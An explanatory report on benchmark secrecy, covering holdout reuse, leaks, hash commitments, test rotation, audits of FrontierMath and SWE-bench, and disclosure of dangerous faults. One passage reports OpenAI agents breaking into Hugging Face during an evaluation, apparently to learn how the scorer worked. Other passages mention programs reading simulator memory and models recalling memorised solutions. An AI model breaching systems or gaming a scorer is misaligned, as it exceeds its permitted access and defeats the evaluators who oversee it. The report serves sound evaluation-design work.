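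They replayed 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The automatic Ladder changed only a few places among the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. This contest had little overfitting (adaptation to the particular test items), so the replay shows that the rule does little harm to an honest ranking. The evidence that it stops an attack comes from a simulation of the voting attack, in which ordinary scores quickly became too high while the Ladder's stayed nearly accurate.

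The Ladder is weaker if a developer can open several accounts, because each one starts with a new history. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. A testing body that deals with registered companies can prevent most duplicate accounts by checking identities.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) propose another method, the reusable holdout. A holdout is a set of test items that developers don't train on. The tester compares the robot's score on the practice set with its score on the hidden set. If the scores differ by more than a set amount, the developer receives the hidden score with some random error added. Otherwise, the developer learns only that the two are close.

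For example, the tester might set the limit at a gap of about 4 points. A robot that scores 82% in practice and 81% on the hidden runs gets the answer "close". A robot that scores 82% and 70% gets an approximate hidden score, such as 71%. An honest developer mostly gets the first kind of answer. It reveals almost nothing about the hidden runs, so the tester can give a very large number of these answers before the hidden set stops being a reliable test. The tester can give only a limited number of the second kind.

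The method assumes that the practice and hidden runs come from the same source, which is true of new draws from the public generator but not of hidden families. A robot will usually score lower on hidden families than in practice even if nobody has overfitted, so nearly every answer would use up some of the budget. For these families the tester could report only whether the robot has reached the minimum score, or report nothing until the yearly results. Twenty yes-or-no answers can come out in about a million ways, while a single set of eight family scores, with 50 runs each, can come out in about 46 trillion.

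### How often this happens in practice

The best-known evidence suggests that ordinary developers overfit much less than the theory allows. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants received scores on one part of the test data throughout each competition, while another part decided the final ranking. Overfitting would have made scores on the first part noticeably higher than scores on the second, but the two were generally close.

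In most competitions the two scores were almost equal, even after as many as 35,000 submissions. Where the top submissions' two scores differed, the gap was typically less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing test data make machine learning more reliable. The similarity between programs that Mania and colleagues measured may partly explain why the scores were so close, since chance affects similar programs' scores in mostly the same way.

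These competitions took place in 2019 or earlier, when people wrote most submissions themselves, but more recent work suggests the same conclusion. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) analyzed automated searches for the best settings of a learning program. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning, in which the final settings look better on the validation data but do worse on new data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls it surprising how well public scores predicted the final ranking in the Kaggle study.

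The exceptions matter more for a robot test. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, Roelofs and colleagues found five with large differences. One had split its data unevenly, and three had a public or final test set of between 90 and 209 items. The fifth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. A sensor test with 4,000 runs in two buildings under four hidden families resembles the fifth, because its real variety is far smaller than the number of runs. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items as protection. The delivery robot's tester can easily reach that number by drawing more runs from the same families, but not by creating new families.

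### Leaks of the test material

A tester can't test a program without showing it the test. If the program runs on the developer's computer, every camera image passes through that computer, and one saved recording of a fogged-up lens reveals that condensation is one of the hidden families. The same is true if the program sits behind an API, an online interface that receives inputs and returns answers. Truong, Wang and colleagues contrast this with school exams in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* A student forgets most of the questions, but an AI provider can log every one and later train on it, deliberately or by accident.

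ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests use puzzles with colored grids, which the AI model receives as grids of digits. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next version of the test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the digits by their correct colors, although the prompt contained neither the color code nor the name of the test. The model must have seen a good deal of ARC material in training. Thousands of copies of the public puzzles could explain this, so it doesn't prove that hidden puzzles leaked.

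Information attached to the test can also reveal the answers. In the HiggsML contest, participants had to pick out signs of the Higgs boson from records of particle collisions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains that each record had a statistical weight, which almost certainly gave away the right answer, so the organizers left the weights out of the test data. In a robot test, a file name, a timestamp or the length of a run could give away a hidden condition. A crash report that mentions "condensation_module" could reveal that the test includes condensation, even to developers who haven't seen any of the images. The tester can give developers full logs from practice runs and hold back logs from hidden runs until it retires the conditions.

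People can also leak hidden parts. Suppose 20 engineers and reviewers know about a hidden family, and each has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, by talking to a friend or changing employers. The chance of at least one leak within three years is $1-0.99^{60}$, or 45%. If only five people know about the family, the chance is 14%. Showing each outside reviewer only one of the four families therefore makes a leak of any given family much less likely.

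Capable AI agents may look for the hidden parts of a test themselves. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently mainly to find out how the scorer worked. A delivery robot's program needs much less skill to find hidden information if it runs on the same computer as the simulator, because it may be able to read the robot's true position or the time of the next fault from the computer's memory.

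Running the program on the tester's machines, without a network connection, closes most of these routes. The developer hands over the finished program, and the tester installs it on one computer and puts the simulator and scorer on another. The link between them carries only sensor readings in one direction and wheel commands in the other. After each run, the tester restores the program to its original state so that it keeps no data from that run. After the last run, the tester erases the computer that held the program and releases the scores.

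This arrangement requires developers to trust the tester with their software, which may be their most valuable property. It also doesn't work for models offered only through an API. In that case the tester has to rely on the developer's contractual promise not to store the inputs, and should assume that the material will eventually leak.

### Proving that nobody changed the test

If the tester keeps the conditions secret until September, a developer whose robot fails may suspect that the tester changed them after seeing the programs. The tester can rule this out with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a 256-bit number. Changing one character produces a different number, and nobody knows how to construct two files with the same number.

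On 1 March, the tester collects the hidden conditions in a file, adds a long random number $r$, and publishes

$$h=H(\text{file},\,r)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. The hash reveals nothing useful about the file. In September, the tester releases the file and $r$, and anyone can compute the hash and compare it with the number from March. If they match, the tester hasn't changed the file.

The random number $r$ keeps developers from guessing the hidden conditions. If the tester hashed each run's condition separately and left out $r$, a developer could hash all 420,000 conditions that the delivery robot's generator can produce, which takes a laptop about a second, and look for matches. The tester also needs a separate hash for each part with its own release date. Otherwise, proving in September 2027 that the seeds were unchanged would also reveal families that have to stay hidden until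 2030.

Before publishing a seed's hash, the tester could try thousands of seeds and pick one that suits a favored robot. To prevent this, the tester can announce that the final seed will combine the secret seed with a public random number, such as the result of a national lottery drawn after the submission deadline. This keeps the tester from choosing the simulated noise and failures, and developers from predicting them.

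### Retiring old parts and adding new ones

Some leakage is unavoidable, so the tester needs a schedule for replacing hidden parts. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into a validation set, which developers can use to tune their programs, after each round. The Monopoly test GNOME similarly released small batches of used changes. For the delivery robot, the schedule could be:

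| Round | Hidden families in the test | Moved to the practice set afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Lidar interference, frame order, condensation, clock error | Lidar interference |
| September 2028 | Frame order, condensation, clock error, new family A | Frame order |
| September 2029 | Condensation, clock error, new families A and B | Condensation, clock error |
| September 2030 | New families A, B, C and D | New family A |

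Each round after the first keeps two or three families from the previous round unchanged. Without them, if scores rose from 60% to 70%, nobody could tell whether the robots had improved or the new families were easier. A reference robot can also show the difference in difficulty, but the result depends on which robot is used, so using both comparisons is safer.

The unchanged families also reveal leaks. Suppose that in 2028 an old reference robot scores 50% on the three older families and 45% on new family A, while a company's latest robot scores 80% and 62%. Subtracting the reference robot's 5-point drop to correct for difficulty, as with the public-hidden gap, reduces the latest robot's drop from 18 points to 13. The remaining drop suggests that the latest robot's developers knew something about the older families, though they could also have guessed them or learned about them from last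 year's scores. In any of these cases, the older families no longer measure the response to an unforeseen fault, and the tester should retire them early.

The tester shouldn't release everything it has retired. After the HiggsML contest, the organizers hesitated but published the complete dataset of 818,238 collisions. Later users had far more data than the contestants had, but nobody could check independently whether a new method had overfitted. If the tester publishes its code for simulating condensation but withholds a few recordings from real fogged-up cameras, it can later check whether training on the published version helps with the real fault.

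Making a new family takes much more work than generating new seeds, which takes almost none. *Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (Bercasio, Wong and Dannenhauer, 2023) measured this work in Monopoly and a version of the shooting game Doom, both test beds from SAIL-ON. A program proposed at least a hundred or so rule changes for each game. A developer then picked a promising one, added it to the game, and ran an existing agent with and without it. Finding, adding and testing one change took two to four hours, not counting the initial work of describing the game in the program's formal language, which varied with the game and the developer's skill.

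Eleven of the 12 Monopoly changes altered the agent's win rate by more than 9 points, which made them useful by Bercasio and colleagues' standard. Several would be hard to defend as realistic, such as a rule that players pay no rent unless the property's owner is in jail. A sensor tester also needs field evidence and an outside review for each hidden family. If the work therefore takes ten times as long, a new family would take 20 to 40 hours, and two a year would take one engineer one to two weeks. Even if the true figure is several times higher, rotation is little work compared with building the simulator.

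### How ARC Prize and AILuminate divide their tests

Two organizations that test AI models have published detailed accounts of how they handle this. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, uses puzzles and games that people can solve without special knowledge. MLCommons, an AI industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which checks how chat systems respond to hazardous requests in 12 categories.

| | ARC Prize (ARC-AGI-3) | MLCommons (AILuminate v1.0) |
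|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 25 demonstration games | A tenth of the practice prompts |
| For practice | The same 25 games | 12,000 prompts per language, the full set on request |
| Hidden from developers | 55 semi-private and 55 private games | 12,000 official prompts per language |
| Relation of hidden to public items | Deliberately different | Two parts of one collection |
| Scorer | Public formula | Open-source for offline practice, private for the official test |

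ARC Prize sends the semi-private games to AI companies' APIs and requires the companies to promise not to keep any data. It calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges that some material may still leak. Only a few trusted partners have access to the private games, which it uses to decide its prize competition. Its main long-term defense is to release a new version of the whole test about once a year. The delivery robot's tester could divide its families in the same way, using one group for companies that insist on running their own software and another for programs that the tester runs itself.

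According to its *Robust Assessment Standard*, MLCommons commissioned more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into practice and official sets. Its online practice test uses the same private evaluator as the official test, so developers can learn how the evaluator judges their answers without seeing the official prompts. For a robot, the equivalent would be a server that scores practice runs with the official scoring program.

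The split makes the two AILuminate sets about equally hard, so a difference between practice and official scores is easy to interpret. But *ARC-AGI-3* warns that if hidden items are of the same kind as the public ones, a company can generate millions of similar items and train on them until hardly anything in the hidden set is new. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests, and it deliberately made the hidden games of the third unlike the public ones. In one early trial, researchers wrote supporting software for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after seeing only three public games. With it, the model scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. It had scored 0% on both without the software.

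AILuminate's arrangement works when the corruption families are published, only the draws are hidden, and training on millions of similar draws is welcome. If the families themselves are hidden, the tester needs ARC Prize's approach.

ARC Prize also watches the difference between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking difference can mean that the semi-private set has leaked, but such differences are hard to interpret. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, reports that his system scored 76.1% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. He attributes the drop partly to the usual loss on new puzzles, and partly to an unreliable connection and the API's no-retention mode, a measure against leaks that switched off some of the system's tools.

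It can also be unclear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's current policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, and ARC Prize expects higher scores on the semi-private games. The designers may have intended the public games to be easier and later observed that they were harder. If a robot tester wrongly assumed that its practice set was easier than its hidden set, it could mistake a leak for an improvement, so it should measure the difficulty of both sets with reference robots before the first official run.

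## What does secrecy cost, and who checks the hidden part?

Testing reference robots on a hidden set measures how hard the set is, but a set can be hard simply because it contains mistakes. If only the tester can see the conditions, few people can notice those mistakes. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from repeating a result, lets whoever holds the hidden part favor one developer, and can keep people from learning that their robots have a dangerous fault.

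### Errors in private and public tests

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, uses to test AI models. Only 12 of the original 350 problems were public. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that its own AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and dropped 12 in the version released on 12 June, together 42% of the original set, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

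Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the correction raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models similar. That is reassuring for a ranking, but less so for a test with a pass threshold. Suppose a mistake makes a tenth of the delivery robot's hidden runs impossible. A robot that would succeed in 65% of sound runs then scores 58.5% and misses the 60% minimum. Every other robot also loses a tenth of its score, so the ranking does not reveal the mistake.

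Public tests have serious errors too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, each with automated tests that decide whether an AI model's solution is right. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each candidate. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least 59.4% of them (82 tasks) had serious flaws, such as tests that demanded a function name the task never mentioned. Because OpenAI audited only tasks the model often failed, this isn't the error rate for the whole set, but the 82 tasks show that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed.

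OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken, while experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, though it didn't examine the unflagged ones in the same depth.

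Broken tasks can also inflate a model's score. If no model could pass the 200 broken tasks, the highest possible score would be 73%, yet the best models reached 80.3%. They must have passed at least 56 of them, some of which have tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution.

| Test | Faulty material | Who found the errors | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Almost all private | Epoch AI, which made the test | 147 of 350 problems corrected or removed |
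| SWE-bench Verified | Public | OpenAI, which had selected the tasks | 82 of 138 audited tasks flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro | Public | OpenAI and Datacurve, an outside company | About 30% of 731 tasks broken |

These audits used different definitions of an error and chose their items differently, so they don't show that private tests contain more errors than public ones. Publishing a test doesn't guarantee that its errors will be found quickly. OpenAI published its audit of SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing the set, and Epoch AI took almost a year to correct a misstated problem among the few it had made public.

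But publication lets more people look for errors. VentureBeat reported in May 2026, about two months before OpenAI's audit, that Datacurve had found wrong verdicts in roughly a third of the SWE-bench Pro trials it reviewed. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, so it had a motive to look for faults, and readers have reason to be cautious about its figure. No competitor could have done the same with FrontierMath's private problems. If each reviewer has a 10% chance of spotting a particular error, three reviewers have a 27% chance of finding it and fifty have a 99.5% chance, if all fifty actually look.

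Because SWE-bench Verified was public, models were exposed to its contents. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes.

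Someone testing a robot could add a few impossible runs to the hidden set. For example, they could give the robot the wrong room number for its parcel. If the robot still goes to the right room, it must have information it shouldn't have. These runs would have to be left out of the score.

### When a bug looks like a weakness

In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected two problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, according to the change log in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The grading program for one had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2, and the other had an error in its problem statement. GPT-5.2 Pro gained a point on each, which raised its score on the 48-problem set by about 4 percentage points. Before the corrections, readers would have attributed those lost points to the model.

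The same could happen with the delivery robot's hidden clock-error family. Suppose the real fault makes lidar scans arrive with timestamps 200 milliseconds too old, but a wrong sign in the tester's code puts the timestamps 200 milliseconds in the future. Some robot programs discard any message with a future timestamp, so these robots would lose all their lidar data. An engineer who could read the code might find the wrong sign in minutes, but the developer of a robot that fails sees only a low score for an unnamed family.

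An easy check is to set the severity to zero and confirm that the results match the clean runs, but it would miss this bug because zero is the same with either sign. A better check is to give an engineer the written description of the fault without the code and ask for a program that corrects for it. If the program shifts the timestamps by 200 milliseconds and the robot performs worse, the code doesn't match the description.

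The tester also has to be able to correct old results. Epoch AI could regrade stored answers after the grading fault, but it had to rerun the stronger models on the misstated problem. Similarly, a robot tester can recalculate scores from recordings if the scorer was wrong, but a simulator bug requires new runs. If the tester erases submitted programs after the evaluation, each developer should keep an exact copy for reruns. A published hash of the program proves that the copy hasn't changed.

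When a test is public, outsiders can do much of this checking themselves. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes reproducing the score OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 and fixing several problems in the testing software along the way. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, Epoch AI measured 84.5% for GPT-5, with a standard error of 2.2 points. OpenAI's figure of 85.7% is within one standard error of that result.

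Epoch AI and OpenAI obtained different FrontierMath scores. OpenAI may have used better supporting software or more computing time. It may also have tested on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of the later 290. Readers without access to the private problems couldn't test any of these explanations.

### The dispute over access to FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024. It first disclosed OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. In January, a contractor complained publicly that mathematicians who had written problems didn't know about this support.

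Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized. He said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, that OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and that the two organizations had agreed verbally not to use them for training. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called the public presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful".

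According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share problems with anyone else. Epoch AI was still finishing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The contract barred Epoch AI from publicly naming OpenAI without its permission, but allowed Epoch AI to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI conceded that it hadn't done so systematically.

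OpenAI had not replied when Fortune published its article. Nat McAleese, who worked at OpenAI, later denied that the company had trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide the development of o1 or o3. He said OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce.

Outsiders had no way to verify this. Some critics also worried that, even with a ban on training, a company that owns the problems could score every experimental model on them and keep whatever raises the score. Other companies couldn't use the problems this way.

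The best available check is to compare problems OpenAI can see with problems it can't. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results for GPT-5.4 Pro:

| Part of FrontierMath | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant, and the two point in opposite directions. This is mild evidence against a large advantage from access. The 10-point difference in the easier tiers has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so it is compatible with an advantage of 20 points. OpenAI also had the questions, though not the solutions, for the 53 held-out problems in those tiers. The scores predate the June correction, so many of the problems contained errors. The comparison also doesn't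 correct for difficulty. Testing another company's model on the same two groups could provide the reference needed for the public-hidden gap.

A robot tester that takes money from a robot maker can limit the problem by keeping the hidden families from every company, including the sponsor, and by naming its sponsors before the first run. Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's funding and access alongside its FrontierMath results. When xAI paid for an evaluation of Grok 4, Epoch AI disclosed the payment and said it had signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes all results regardless of how the model performs.

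### If the tester knows about a dangerous failure

Suppose the September 2027 run shows that a robot with condensation on its camera lens drives into people. Under the planned schedule, the tester doesn't disclose this failure until after the September 2029 round. Suppose also that 1,000 of these robots work 2,000 hours a year each. If condensation forms once in 10,000 hours and one case in 100 injures someone, the fleet injures two people a year, or about four before disclosure, and no gain in the accuracy of a test score justifies those injuries.

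The objection applies even before the run, because the tester already suspected in March 2027 that condensation could cause trouble, and developers could have trained for it if they had known. The need to test robots on unforeseen faults is a good reason to withhold some faults, but not the worst ones. A tester can publish any fault that has already injured someone or looks likely to, and draw its hidden families from the rest, which can still be used to test whether a robot notices that something is wrong and stops.

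After a dangerous result, the tester can tell the developer privately, publish the fault after a fixed delay, or replace the family:

| Response | Who benefits | Effect on the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the developer privately | Users of that company's robots, once it has a remedy | The company knows the family, while others still don't |
| Publish after a fixed delay | Users of all robots, including models that never took the test | The family moves to the practice set |
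| Replace the family | Nobody directly, but disclosure no longer leaves a gap in the test | Robots face a new surprise, but results are harder to compare with last year's |

If the tester reveals the hidden family only to companies whose robots fail, a company could enter a weak early version just to learn what the family is. The tester can avoid this by informing every participant on the same day. Newcomers would still face the family unprepared, so the tester should report their scores separately.

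Private notice also works only if the developer acts on it. In the United States, a carmaker must notify the road-safety regulator within five working days of determining that its vehicles have a safety defect. Where no such duty exists, a developer might quietly fix new robots and leave the old ones in service. Setting a publication date gives the developer a reason to act quickly.

Computer security researchers have long used such dates. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. For the delivery robot, 90 days from the end of the runs would be 14 December 2027, well before the next round.

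The comparison is limited, though, because security researchers delay publication to keep criminals from exploiting an unfixed flaw, whereas condensation forms on a lens whether or not anyone has published the fault. The tester should warn users about faults of this kind immediately. Lidar interference is different because someone could cause it deliberately.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how software companies should receive reports of security vulnerabilities and publish remedies, and a 2023 guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, covers the same process in federal agencies. Both concern flaws in systems that people use, and neither settles how long a tester may keep a test condition secret.

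Replacing a family costs money but does not reduce safety. At the earlier rough estimate of 20 to 40 hours per family, one engineer could replace all four in two to four weeks. The bigger problem with replacing all four is that the tester would have no shared family for comparing one year's results with the next. The tester can mostly avoid this by replacing only the families that revealed a danger and keeping the others on their normal schedule.

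Before anyone enters, the tester should announce what will end a hidden family's secrecy early, such as a collision with a person. It can then warn developers and users without deciding case by case whether keeping the next test secret matters more than the warning. The warning can describe the fault and the robot's behavior but leave out the code and recordings, which the tester can still use to check a promised repair.

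### Checks on the hidden part

The outside engineers who review the evidence for each hidden family can also look for errors in its code. If two of them work separately, the overlap between their lists indicates how many errors both have missed. Let $a$ and $b$ be the numbers of errors they find and $m$ the number they have in common. The estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{ab}{m}$$

If one reviewer finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find, but both reviewers tend to notice the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap $m$ and makes the estimate too low.

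AI systems make such reviews cheaper without adding people who could leak the conditions, and both Epoch AI and OpenAI used them, but they don't replace human judgment. When OpenAI's engineers reviewed the same SWE-bench Pro tasks as AI agents supervised by a researcher, the engineers marked a quarter more tasks as broken and were more than twice as likely to name overly lenient tests as a problem.

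Reviewers need the test files, but files shared with them can end up in training data. OpenAI advises test makers to password-protect posted data and developers to filter their training data for canary strings, distinctive character sequences that mark a file as test material. The password blocks automated collection, but the canary string works only if developers choose to look for it.

Alternatively, a second team can build its own hidden set from the public specification, without seeing the first. This adds no new way for the first set to leak, and it shows whether a result depends on who chose the faults. If the delivery robot beats the reference robot by 20 points on the first team's families but by only 5 on the second team's, either its advantage is much less general than it first appeared or one of the sets has a bug. Two teams with four families each also give a more precise average.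 If scores vary between families as much as they did for the four-legged robot, the 95% interval shrinks from about ±35 points to ±18.

Some tests don't need hidden answers. Epoch AI has assembled 68 unsolved mathematics problems, so there are no answers to leak, and a computer can check any proposed proof. Someone still has to check the questions. Epoch AI warns that 18 of them, which it had AI translate into the checking program's language, may contain errors. A robot test can't use this method because it has to keep the fault the robot will face secret, even if its scoring program is public.

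Readers who can't see the hidden set need a report about it. For the delivery robot, the report could give the number of hidden families (four, with two affecting the camera and two the lidar), the number of runs, and the reference robot's combined score on all four. It should also name the sponsors and reviewers. It should list every correction and the scores it changed, as Epoch AI does in its change log.

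The description of the families has to stay broad until the tester retires them. A developer may be able to think of 25 plausible camera faults but only five that affect the lens, and could add those five to a robot's training with little effort.
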